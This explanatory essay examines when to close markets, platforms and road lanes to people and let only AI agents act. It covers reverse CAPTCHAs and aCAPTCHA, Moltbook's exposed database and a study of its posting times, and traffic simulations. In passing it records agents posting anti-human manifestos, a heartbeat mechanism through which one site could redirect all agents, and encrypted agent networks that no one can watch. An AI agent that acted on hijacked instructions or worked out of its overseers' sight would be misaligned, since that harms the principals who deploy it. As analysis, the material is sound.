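# When to close a domain to people and let only AI agents operate in it

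## What it means to close a domain to people

Some markets, online platforms and workplaces now give people no way to act in them. One is a marketplace that opened in spring 2026 and serves only AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents Now Shop Without Humans as Headless Merchants Process 31K Transactions*, reported that the sellers there have no checkout page for people and that 894 agents made more than 31,000 transactions in the first week. The agents' purchases ranged from a search of company filings to the mailing of a paper letter.

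A domain is a bounded setting, such as a market, a platform, a protocol or a road lane, with its own rules about who may enter and what they may do. A domain is closed if only AI agents or other automated systems may act in it, as in a marketplace where only agents trade. It is mixed if people and automated systems act side by side, as in a web shop that both shoppers and their agents visit.

Mining companies closed domains to people before there were AI agents to operate in them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) counts 1,070 driverless haul trucks operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. Western Australia's regulator, WorkSafe WA, warns in its code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* that adding autonomous machines to a manned operation may create risks beyond those of conventional mining. That is a reason to separate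 people from the machines, but it doesn't determine which of them should be removed.

Agent-only sites multiplied quickly online. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) mentions a directory that, by February 2026, listed more than 50 active sites in 12 categories, including forums, professional networking and games.

### Three roles a person can hold

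People can have three roles in a domain: participant, principal and overseer. A participant acts inside the domain, for example by trading, posting, driving or deciding. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An overseer is responsible for watching the domain and has the power to intervene in it. Closing a domain to people removes them as participants, by definition. Whether it also removes them as principals and overseers depends on how the domain is built and run.

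When a haul truck becomes autonomous, the machine takes over the driving, but a person may still decide where the load goes. NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant*, a government guideline, uses an international standard's definition of "autonomous mode", in which the machine performs all its safety-critical and earth-moving functions without operator interaction. A note adds that an operator may still supply the destination.

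Agent markets usually have principals on both sides. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a shopper with an assistant or a platform whose service agents deal with shoppers. How much the principal decides varies widely. Someone who tells an agent to book a given room at a given price has already made the decision, while someone who tells it to make a million dollars has left almost everything to the agent. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) see development heading towards instructions like the second and describe two ways the law might respond. It could require a registered person or firm to answer for everything an agent does when it enters a contract, or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with their own assets that a court can seize. Under the second scheme, a domain could conceivably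 run without principals.

Having an agent is also very different from overseeing one. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents bargained for people, participants with the weaker model often felt as fairly treated as the others, even though they did measurably worse, according to Practical Ecommerce.

People can still oversee a domain after they stop participating in it. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) sketches an economy in which agents put up tokens as collateral and forfeit them for misconduct. Panels of people review contested penalties, audit the agents' scores and, in rare cases, override the automatic rules. The proposal is purely theoretical, but it gives a coherent picture of a market where only agents trade and people keep final authority.

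### A ladder of closure

Domains close by degrees, and four rungs cover most cases.

The least closed domains are mixed, with both people and agents operating in them. Shahidi and colleagues expect many websites to offer data-rich endpoints for agents alongside ordinary pages for people. A market can also be mixed because only one side uses agents. The description of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation environment for studying agent markets, includes one-sided markets in which only the customers or only the businesses deploy agents. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) treats people and machines in such settings as a single social system in which each influences how the other behaves. If that is right, removing the people changes how the machines behave, so a good record in a mixed domain is weak evidence that it would work well once closed.

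On the second rung, the rules admit everyone, but speed or price favours agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of holiday lets, where an agent can start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027 and keep many such negotiations going at once. A person can still ring the landlord, but with only one offer and probably late. Price can also favour people instead. The network company Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl feature, for example, lets a site's owner charge agents for crawling it.

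The third rung admits only agents and keeps people as principals and observers. On kody.exchange, a service that opens temporary chatrooms for agents, two agents can work through a software fault while their owners follow every message on a read-only web page. The company tells users that they can step in whenever they want. Since they can't post from the page, this presumably means instructing their own agent, so each owner can influence only one side of the conversation.

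At the highest level of closure, only agents act and no people watch. The Pilot Protocol, a network layer that gives agents their own addresses and encrypted connections, comes close. Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, examined the 626 agents registered there on 11 February 2026 and found 1,567 trust links between them, with 412 of the agents in one connected group. Calin could not tell what passed along those links, writing that "we cannot read a single word they say." By the end of July the network had 250,000 agents, according to Beyatte (2026) in *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own*.

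Calin's claim that most of these agents found and installed the protocol without human direction deserves some caution, because Calin works for the company that runs the network and acknowledges that the data cannot separate these agents from ones that people deployed by hand. "Nobody watching" is true only in the sense that no one can see all the messages. End-to-end encryption hides them from the network, but the owner of a machine at either end could in principle keep a log.

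The top two rungs have the same entry rule but differ in what people can see. Going dark is therefore a separate decision from closing and needs its own justification. The two are easy to conflate because an interface built only for agents is hard for people to follow, even when nobody means to hide anything. Shahidi and colleagues note that agent-only storefronts may be attractive for their speed, but that dealings there become harder for consumers to inspect.

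### Closure by rule and closure in fact

A domain can be closed to people without anyone having decided to close it. The standard example is stock trading on scales below one second. No exchange forbids people to try to trade in half a second, but the physicist Neil Johnson, quoted in Trebuchet on a 2013 study of such trading, observed that the algorithms run so fast that "humans are unable to participate in real time". This is closure in fact, because people are allowed to enter but cannot keep up. The agent marketplace is closed by rule, since its entrance is designed so that no person can get in.

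A domain can also be declared closed to people without keeping them out. 1F916 is a public forum "whose citizens are AI agents", but according to its front page, quoted in a post by Rheingold (2026), nothing stops human visitors from posting by hand, since "the walls are an invitation, not a fence". Moltbook, a social network for agents, requires them to solve a CAPTCHA for entry, yet *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites an estimate that human influence may lie behind a majority of its active accounts.

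Private firms can also close a domain by rule for commercial reasons. Shahidi and colleagues write that platforms might restrict direct access and make users go through the platform's preferred agents. They compare an agent supplied by the platform to shoes borrowed at a bowling alley, which are convenient but of no use elsewhere. The customer is still a principal, but the agent's maker may gain by steering the purchase.

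The distinction matters because a rule is made by someone who can give reasons for it and repeal it, whereas closure in fact has no such person. Each trading firm that bought a faster machine had an ordinary motive for doing so, and none of them needed to justify the result. Closure in fact is also harder to undo. Repealing a ban takes one decision, but letting people back into sub-second trading would mean slowing down everyone else.

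### Origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, offers the fullest framework for separate economies of agents. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and it classifies these economies along two dimensions.

Agent economies can differ in origin. An economy can be intentional, built for a purpose such as safe experiment, or emergent, formed as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Shahidi and colleagues similarly distinguish existing markets that adapt to agents gradually from "agent-first" markets, which have every process arranged around agents from the start. Existing markets climb the ladder as they adapt, while agent-first markets begin near the top.

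The other dimension is permeability, or how much events inside and outside the sandbox can affect each other. Together, the two dimensions give four kinds of sandbox. An emergent, fully permeable sandbox is AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading roughly there by default. An intentional, impermeable sandbox is a laboratory. Early proposals for AI sandboxes described intentional, permeable ones. An emergent, impermeable sandbox could come about if people and AIs found it awkward to do business with each other.

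Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", and one of their examples shows why. Two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One yields, and the other compensates it in a currency made for agents. If nothing can leave the sandbox, neither assistant can book the accommodation, and the currency can't buy anything that either user wants. A sealed economy can't supply anyone with goods, but it suits experiments because its designers can still learn from it.

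The practical question is therefore how much permeability to allow, and no single actor can settle it. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property that results from human choices and depends, among other things, on the share of all economic activity that runs through the sandbox. If one exchange refuses to convert agent currency into dollars, its customers can go to another that will. Each firm that connects its agents to the outside gains from it, but everyone bears the risk that a crash inside the sandbox will spread outward. Tomašev and colleagues also call permeability a controllable design variable, but the control they have in mind requires many parties to act together. They think this difficulty is why the default is so likely to prevail.

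Closure determines who may act inside a domain, while permeability is how far the domain's effects travel outside it. Sub-second trading is closed to people in practice but highly permeable, because it affects the value of other people's savings. A poker game played for matchsticks is open to people and barely permeable. Closing a domain to people therefore does nothing by itself to protect those outside it.

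Tomašev and colleagues want to insulate the human economy from instability that could spill over from agent markets, and a separate agent currency appeals to them partly as a buffer. They recommend liability rules that can treat a group of coordinated agents as one accountable entity; open standards for communication between agents; oversight that combines automated monitors with human reviewers; supervised pilot schemes; and retraining together with a stronger social safety net. None of these requires excluding people. Some of their proposals instead require people to be involved, such as the suggestion that the person behind an agent should have to prove they are a unique human being before collecting certain benefits. They also allow that some domains "may always require active human decision-making". Anyone who cites the paper in favour of agent-only markets therefore needs a separate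 argument for excluding people.

### What a case for closure has to answer

Hadfield and Koh ask how much efficiency is lost by requiring humans in the loop, and they describe a relevant model by Zhong. In the model, decisions pass along a chain, and each decider may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order puts last the deciders with the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of introducing one. At present those are likely to be people, but Hadfield and Koh think further progress could reverse the order "or even leave humans out entirely". The model covers only two-way choices in which the right action is known, so it is much simpler than a market or a motorway. Still, it shows what would have to be true of people for leaving them out to improve the result.

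Anyone closing a domain to people has five questions to answer. The first is how high the adoption share must be, and what happens to the rest. The adoption share is the fraction of users or traffic that automated systems already handle. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their scheme for sharing resources by auction assumes everyone takes part, and that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other provision.

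Closing a domain also raises the question of whether it would be safer without people, and whether the gain would be large enough to justify a ban when a milder restriction might achieve most of it. Containment depends on how easily things cross the domain's boundary, and on what stops a failure inside from reaching people who never chose to be involved.

Exit refers to what those people can fall back on. They might have a parallel channel, which lets a person get the same good or service without an agent. They might have an exit right, which is an enforceable power to withdraw themselves, their agent and their assets without losing the good that the domain supplies. If they have neither, they must use an agent to get what the domain supplies.

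People may still oversee a domain after it is closed to them. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, AI monitors watch the market in real time, automated adjudicators handle what the monitors flag, and human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. An error that the monitors miss would not reach a person through this process, and a closed domain has no ordinary human traders or drivers who might notice it.

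## How a domain keeps people out, and how well it works

A domain closed by rule needs a way to tell agents from people at its entrance. Operators have tried interfaces that only software can use, time limits too short for a person, puzzles that favour software, and credentials that tie an agent to its maker or principal. None of these easily stops a person from staying outside and telling an agent what to do.

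### Interfaces and time limits

The simplest barrier is to build no page for people and accept only requests in a fixed format through an application programming interface (API), a channel programs use to exchange data. The server checks that each request has the right form and usually that it carries a valid key, a string of characters that works like a password. This keeps out casual visitors, but it doesn't distinguish agents from simple scripts or from people who write requests by hand. On the agent forum 1F916, whose front page Rheingold quotes, there are no accounts and "the key is the citizen", so whoever holds a key counts as an agent.

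A time limit is a stricter barrier. The server sets a deadline that software can meet but a person can't, and rejects any later response. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the relevant human limits from psychology. People read about 238 words a minute, type about 40, and need more than a third of a second for even a simple choice. A deadline of a tenth of a second is therefore too short for anyone to react to what they have just seen.

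A speed requirement doesn't rule out decisions that people made earlier. A person who writes a trading program on Monday has settled much of what it will do on Tuesday, however fast it runs. The requirement also admits any fast program, whether or not it can reason, and may exclude an agent that runs on a small model or a distant server.

### Reverse CAPTCHAs

An ordinary CAPTCHA, such as a line of distorted letters, relies on a task that is easy for people but hard for computers. Xu and colleagues describe how machine learning gradually removed that difference, until services such as Google's reCAPTCHA largely replaced puzzles with scores based on visitors' behaviour. A reverse CAPTCHA uses a task that software can do far faster than people, to let software in and keep unaided people out.

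Many reverse CAPTCHAs check only for automation. Xu and colleagues looked at several open-source ones, with challenges such as listing prime numbers, decoding text or writing a sentence whose character codes add up to a given total. They argue that a ten-line script can solve these without reasoning, so passing shows that a program is responding but not whether it is an agent.

Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried a maths puzzle with deliberately hard-to-read text, which Secilmis describes in *Prove You Are a Robot*. The server chose a type of problem, filled in the numbers and spelled them out in a randomly chosen language. It then scrambled the text with alternating capitals, stray symbols and broken spacing. The agent had to solve the problem before the challenge expired. In one example, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at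 a combined 118 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles an hour until they meet. Every number is written in Toki Pona, a small constructed language. The bird flies 116 × 100/118, or about 98.3 miles.

A person who gave up on the puzzle could still sign up in the ordinary way, so it gave agents a separate way in without keeping people out. By August 2026 Browser Use had retired it, and the company now tells customers to create an API key and give it to their agent. Agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can instead use a payment protocol called x402. Secilmis doesn't say why the company dropped the puzzle. One plausible reason is that a business needs to know who will pay and who will answer for misuse, and it can't learn either from a solved puzzle.

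### aCAPTCHA

Xu and colleagues built aCAPTCHA to test whether an entity is an AI agent. They define an agent by three abilities that a server can test remotely: acting (for example, sending web requests), reasoning about ordinary language, and remembering information from one round to the next. An entity scores 1 for each ability it can use within a time limit, τ, and 0 otherwise. An agent scores 1 on all three, while a script lacks at least one, usually reasoning. People have all three abilities but use them too slowly, so they score 0 on each.

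The test itself is what cryptographers call a security game. A verifier draws a fresh challenge, fixes τ and presents the challenge to whoever wants to enter. It accepts the entrant only if the correct answer arrives within τ. Xu and colleagues want the game to have two properties:

- **Soundness:** anything that lacks one of the three abilities gets in with a probability of at most ε, a small number.
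- **Completeness:** a genuine agent gets in with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for mistakes and slow connections.

Xu and colleagues prove soundness by assuming that non-agents can solve a challenge in time with probability at most ε, which is almost the same as assuming soundness. The proof is valid but shows very little, so soundness in practice depends on whether real challenges are as hard for people and scripts as the proof assumes.

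Each challenge has three rounds. In each round, the entrant reads a dense technical text, such as a laboratory report on enzymes, and answers a question in a few characters. The second text refers to the answer from the first without repeating it, and the third refers to both answers. The texts also include plausible conclusions that later paragraphs overturn, which is meant to defeat keyword searches.

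To find a time limit that excludes people, Xu and colleagues add up the least time a person would need to read the text, choose an answer and type it:

minimum time in seconds = L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9

L is the length of the text and A is the length of the answer, both in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With a ten-token answer, the minimum is about 148 seconds for the average text, which has 682 tokens, and about 82 seconds for the shortest, which has 352. Both exceed the 15-second limit that Xu and colleagues set.

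They then ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the model Claude Opus 4.6. They mention trials on several models but give results only for this one, which had also written the challenge texts. The agent's median time was 7.1 seconds a round, and it kept within the limit in 18 of the 20 sessions.

That 90 per cent measures only speed. A session stops at the first wrong answer, and the 20 sessions produced 47 of a possible 60 rounds. A session that stops early loses at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions must have ended before the third round. The gate therefore rejected a strong agent at least 35 per cent of the time, which is poor completeness.

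The evidence on people comes from 500 attempts that Xu and colleagues simulated using published figures on reading, deciding and typing. The median time was about 250 seconds a round, with almost none under 80. Real people might skim and guess, so a trial with human subjects would be better evidence. Still, the time limit is so far below these times that an unaided person would have very little chance of meeting it.

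The difficulty is keeping out people who have AI help. Xu and colleagues argue that someone who uses a language model as an assistant will be too slow if they do any part of the test themselves. If the model does the whole test, the model and the software around it count as an agent by definition. This is consistent, but it means that a person can let software pass the test on its own and then dictate everything it does inside the domain.

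### Credentials

A credential lets a site check who an agent is and, in some schemes, who it acts for. Some authority enrols the agent or its operator and issues a token, certificate or signing key. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access to accounts, uses such tokens. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol, agents sign their web requests cryptographically so that a site can verify which agent or operator sent them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on those signatures. According to Xu and colleagues, it lets merchants recognise registered agents, link them to the consumers they shop for and control the payment.

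Some identity schemes rely partly on what agents or their operators declare. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, an operator publishes an "Agent Card" listing the agent's abilities. Other parties can verify which web domain the card came from, but the operator writes the list. Google's reCAPTCHA now also uses declared identity to label some traffic as agentic, then scores whether that traffic looks malicious.

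None of this establishes what is using the credential. Xu and colleagues point out that one operator could enrol a person, a script and an agent and give them identical tokens. They propose adding aCAPTCHA as a second layer, so that a site could check both who is asking and whether the entrant has an agent's abilities. The combination would help a shop trace a bad order to a customer, but it wouldn't show whether the customer or the agent chose the order. If somebody had stolen the key, the shop would trace the order to the wrong customer.

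### Moltbook

Moltbook, the best-known attempt at an agent-only domain, had trouble with nearly all of this. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had AI write the code. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people could only watch. But each agent needed a human owner to set it up and claim it with a post on X.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), and by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, published manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. Screenshots spread widely, and some prominent technologists thought they showed machines organising themselves.

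404 Media revealed the security failure on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. The security company Wiz had found the same fault independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages among the exposed data. Outsiders could impersonate any agent and alter existing posts. Moltbook's team closed the last of the gaps about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Moltbook also took the site offline for a time and reset every agent's key.

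Wiz also found in the exposed records that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register and could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so people could and did post as agents. By early February the site listed more than 1.6 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Wiz researcher Gal Nagli, nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person.

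Later that month Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a lobster-themed maths problem in scrambled text that had to accompany each post. Critics soon pointed out that people could get past this check too.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook. It didn't disclose the price, and it hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. Meta seems to have been attracted by Moltbook's system for connecting agents. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a spokesperson praising the founders' "always-on directory" for this purpose. Within days Moltbook had new terms of service that make users responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported.

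Moltbook is still running, but the rush to register is over. Its own count of registered agents grew by fewer than 8,000 in more than five weeks, from 2,888,068 in late April to 2,895,874 in early June. It described 206,839 of the agents listed in June as "human-verified", which presumably means that an owner had claimed them. Although the site is for agents only, it apparently treats a person's vouching for an account as the sign that the account is dependable.

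Far fewer agents have been active than the registration totals suggest. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents, which accounted for more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. As on human forums, a small number of accounts and posts attracted most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. Upvotes differed from those on human forums in rising less than proportionally as discussions grew. These patterns aren't enough to determine who was directing the agents, because agents might pick up the habits of human forums either from their training on human writing or from the people prompting them.

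### What posting times can reveal

Li tried to separate posts prompted by people from those agents made on their own by looking at when agents posted. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system that wakes an agent at intervals to carry out routine tasks. Moltbook's instruction for this "heartbeat", which the programmer Willison reproduces, is to fetch a file from the site and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last check. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule would post at fairly even intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times.

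The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a value of about 0.1. Gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and then 15 hours give a value above 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous.

The data covered 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts over 14 days. Li scored only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, which left 82 per cent of agents unclassified. Li classified 15.3 per cent of the scored agents as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as ambiguous.

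Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the shutdown. Because Moltbook had reset all the keys, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each other. Li also gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, although the reported start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

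Li had no sample of posts of known origin to check the method against, and neither promotional wording nor the profiles of agents' owners was significantly associated with timing. Timing can also mislead, because people can schedule their prompts evenly and an agent can post unevenly if its computer keeps crashing. I take the 54.8 per cent as a sign that people were prompting many of the busier agents, not as a measured share of human-directed accounts.

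The tracing of viral posts provides only limited evidence that people were behind them. Li looked for the earliest post on each of six themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular posters, and the first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the ambiguous range. The accounts behind the other two themes could not be classified by timing. But only 15.3 per cent of scored agents were in the autonomous range, so four accounts picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time. Anti-human posts also fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards, which Li takes as evidence that people had been sustaining them, but the same decline could have occurred if the posts were a joke that had lost its novelty.

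Regular timing doesn't show that an agent is acting without direction either. An OpenClaw agent follows one file that describes its personality and another that describes how to behave on a given platform. Moltbook's version of the second file suggested topics, including something the agent had "helped your human with today". Before the shutdown, 17.2 per cent of posts referred to "my human", which Li attributes to that file. An agent can therefore post at regular intervals and be scored as autonomous while carrying out written instructions from its owner or the platform. Willison saw a larger risk in the heartbeat, because agents kept fetching instructions from the site and whoever controlled it could redirect all of them at once.

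In the clearest case of software acting under direction, four accounts produced about 32 per cent of all the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that a single operator was running a script, although the comments varied enough in wording to leave some doubt. Either way, a test for automation would have given Moltbook no reason to keep these accounts out.

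### What is left of an agent-only domain

A better-built domain might keep people out where Moltbook failed. An operator could require every message in a session to respond, within seconds, to material that nobody could have seen in advance. This would rule out a person composing the replies during the session, which a test at the entrance can't do. People could still give their agents standing instructions about what to argue for, whom to favour and when to stop.

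An operator could also run every agent itself. Xu and colleagues observe that nobody needs to test whether a participant is an agent in such a closed system, because the designer created all of them. The operator can keep outsiders from sending instructions, but it still instructs the agents itself by choosing the models and writing their goals.

The operator of a domain open to other people's agents can verify that software is acting and, with tight enough deadlines, that no person is controlling it moment by moment. But the operator can't verify that no person is directing the software. Better tests won't change this, because someone may have given the agent instructions before the test began, and those instructions may not affect how quickly or how well it performs. It also isn't clear what a wholly undirected agent would be, since somebody has to deploy it. It is more useful to ask how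 much that person decided and how recently.

How much it matters who wrote an agent's instructions depends on why the operator wants people out. If the aim is speed, it hardly matters, as long as nobody has to wait for a person to reply. It matters a great deal if the aim is to observe how agents behave among themselves, and the researcher then needs control over the agents' instructions or at least a full record of them. Excluding people helps least when the aim is to protect a market from human manipulation, because a manipulator can send an agent.

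An operator can assign responsibility for a post without knowing whether it was the user's idea or the agent's. Moltbook's terms, as quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, hold users responsible for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". To apply such a rule, the site needs to know whose agent made the post, which a credential can help establish.

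## How much adoption is enough: evidence from road lanes, junctions and switch-offs

An operator that can keep people out still has to decide whether enough of them have switched to agents. The most detailed evidence comes from traffic engineering, where researchers have spent about two decades simulating roads that people and automated vehicles share. Most of their work looks for an efficiency threshold, the adoption share at which closing part of a road to human drivers stops slowing traffic overall. A coverage threshold limits how many people a closure may cut off. The two thresholds can differ widely. A reserved lane might meet the efficiency threshold at 40 per cent adoption, when most drivers still can't use it.

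### Junctions that take bookings

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a junction where automated cars must reserve a path before entering, instead of waiting for a green light. An approaching car sends the junction's computer its arrival time, speed, size and ability to accelerate and brake. The computer divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path over them. If another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the computer rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. Otherwise, the computer reserves the tiles and sends the car the conditions it must meet.

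Cars pass so close together under this scheme that they have to ignore their sensors inside the junction, because a planned near miss looks like an imminent crash. In simulations with three lanes in each direction, the average delay never rose much above a third of a second. Dresner and Stone put the improvement over traffic lights at roughly a hundredfold.

Human drivers can't take part in this exchange. In *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018) point out that people can read a signal but can't acknowledge it, can't be expected to follow complex commands, react more slowly than autonomous vehicles, and may change speed at any moment. The pure booking system shows human drivers a permanent red light and, as Dresner and Stone accept, would leave those drivers stuck at the junction indefinitely.

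They therefore added a version with working traffic lights. Anyone may cross on green, and an automated car at a red light may cross if it can book tiles that no car with a green light could need. The computer has no data on where the human drivers are, so it treats every place one could be as occupied. This is safe but wasteful, because it keeps whole paths through the junction free for drivers who may not be there.

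Even a few human drivers make the system much less efficient. To study crashes, Dresner and Stone ran each version near its maximum traffic, and the version with 5 per cent human drivers was given only a third as much traffic as the fully automated one. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the version with lights brings little or no improvement over existing junctions when fewer than 90 per cent of vehicles are automated. Dresner and Stone's own results are somewhat more favourable, since average delay fell at lower shares of automation, but they also concede that the benefit is small while many people still drive.

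Once fewer than a tenth of drivers are human, Dresner and Stone propose giving the green light to one lane at a time, which keeps the junction open to people but frees most of it for automated cars. When 5 per cent of drivers in their simulation were human, those drivers waited much longer than average, and in light traffic they waited longer than at an ordinary traffic light. Dresner and Stone think the gain to everyone else far outweighs these delays.

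### The reply from hybrid schemes

Later designs waste less space on absent drivers. Sharon and Stone proposed a hybrid junction in 2017 that uses sensors to find the human drivers who are actually approaching, so that an automated car can cross the path of a green lane when nobody is coming. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, give results for three real junctions in Utah, using traffic counts from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. on one day in March 2019. At one of them, with signals that adapted to traffic, the average delay was:

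| Automated share | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 seconds |
| 50% | 21.8 seconds |
| 90% | 9.2 seconds |
| 100% | 0.9 seconds |

The last tenth of drivers makes the delay at the junction ten times as long, which is an argument for closing it to people. But these drivers add about eight seconds, and over 70 per cent of the possible saving is achieved while people can still drive. I find the difference in seconds more useful than the ratio, because it is what a driver cares about, although a trip through 20 such junctions would take almost three minutes longer.

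Full automation doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, describe simulations by Levin and colleagues in which traffic lights beat first-come, first-served bookings on a main road with five junctions, except when demand was low. One reason is that a single car from a side street can break up a stream of traffic on the main road. In a simulation of downtown Austin, however, bookings cut total travel time by more than half, apparently because traffic could spread out over parallel streets. *LIDSA* (2026) lists newer schemes in which vehicles negotiate with one another and others that assign slots with formal safety guarantees.

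### When a mixture is worse than either group alone

In most of these junction results, mixed traffic does better than human traffic but worse than fully automated traffic. The case for closure would be stronger if mixed traffic did worse than both.

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models traffic in which automated cars brake to restore a safe gap when someone cuts in, and human drivers learn to take advantage of this. In the simulation, a driver will push into a 12-metre gap in front of an automated car but wants about 23 metres in front of another person, who might not give way. Each cut-in makes the cars behind brake. These encounters require one driver of each kind, so their number depends on m(1 − m), where m is the automated share of cars. The number is zero when all cars are human-driven or all are automated, and highest in between.

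A simplified version shows why the worst point comes well before full adoption. Suppose automated cars also bring a benefit in proportion to their share. The net effect on the road's capacity is then:

am − bm(1 − m)

Here a is the size of the benefit and b is the size of the loss from cut-ins. If b is larger than a, the net effect is negative until m reaches 1 − a/b, and is worst at half that share. Song's fuller model gives a similar pattern. Capacity is lowest when about 45 per cent of cars are automated and doesn't exceed the all-human level until the share passes 85 per cent.

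The loss of capacity is modest. With half the cars automated, capacity falls from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300, and the drop ranges from 1 to 9 per cent depending on how long traffic takes to recover from a cut-in. Song also assumes that every human driver knows which cars will yield and exploits them whenever they can gain by it, which seems too cynical. Song's own remedy is to make automated cars less accommodating, so that they sometimes close the gap. If the problem is how automated cars respond to human drivers, reprogramming the cars is an alternative to banning the drivers.

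Parks-Young and Sharon found a similar dip in performance for a different reason. At another of the Utah junctions, they gave automated cars more freedom than human drivers to turn from different lanes. The average delay rose from 83 seconds with no automated cars to 109 seconds with 20 per cent, and it was still above its starting level at 60 per cent. These figures are lower bounds because the queues outgrew the simulator. When both kinds of car followed the same turning rules, the delay fell each time the share of automated cars increased. A likely cause of the rise is that an automated car waiting for a booking blocks the human driver behind it, who has a green light. Liu and colleagues describe this fault in an earlier scheme.

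Other simulations show no dip. In *MIXSim* (2026), an all-human junction took 20.42 minutes to clear after the busy period, compared with 3.58 minutes or less when at least half the vehicles were automated. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found that performance improved until about 60 per cent of vehicles were automated, then levelled off. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) found that capacity rose steadily, but most of the gain came after 75 per cent of vehicles were automated. Capacity was 2.25 per cent higher at that point and 7.52 per cent higher when all vehicles were automated. *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?* (2025) found that traffic without lanes needs about 60 per cent automated vehicles before it shows major advantages.

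The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions. *MIXSim* lets automated vehicles follow at shorter time gaps, so adding more of them raises capacity. Song's model includes people who exploit the automated vehicles. I don't think this evidence supports a general rule that mixing people and machines works worse than having either group alone. Mixing can work worse when people can take advantage of the machines or get stuck behind them, and a designer can check for both problems before deciding to close a domain.

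### The balance condition for a reserved lane

A lane reserved for automated vehicles closes part of a road to human drivers and leaves the rest to mixed traffic, so we can estimate how many automated vehicles are needed to fill the lane.

Take a road with N lanes, one of them reserved. Each ordinary lane can carry q vehicles an hour, and the reserved lane can carry k times as many because automated cars can follow one another more closely. When every lane is full, the road carries (N − 1)q vehicles in the ordinary lanes and kq in the reserved one. If all the automated cars use the reserved lane, their share of the traffic is:

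k/(k + N − 1)

When there are too few automated cars to fill the reserved lane, it has room to spare while human drivers crowd into the others. Once it is full, the extra automated cars use the ordinary lanes. With three lanes that each carry the same flow (k = 1), the reserved lane fills when 33 per cent of cars are automated. If it carries one and a half times the flow of an ordinary lane, it fills at 43 per cent.

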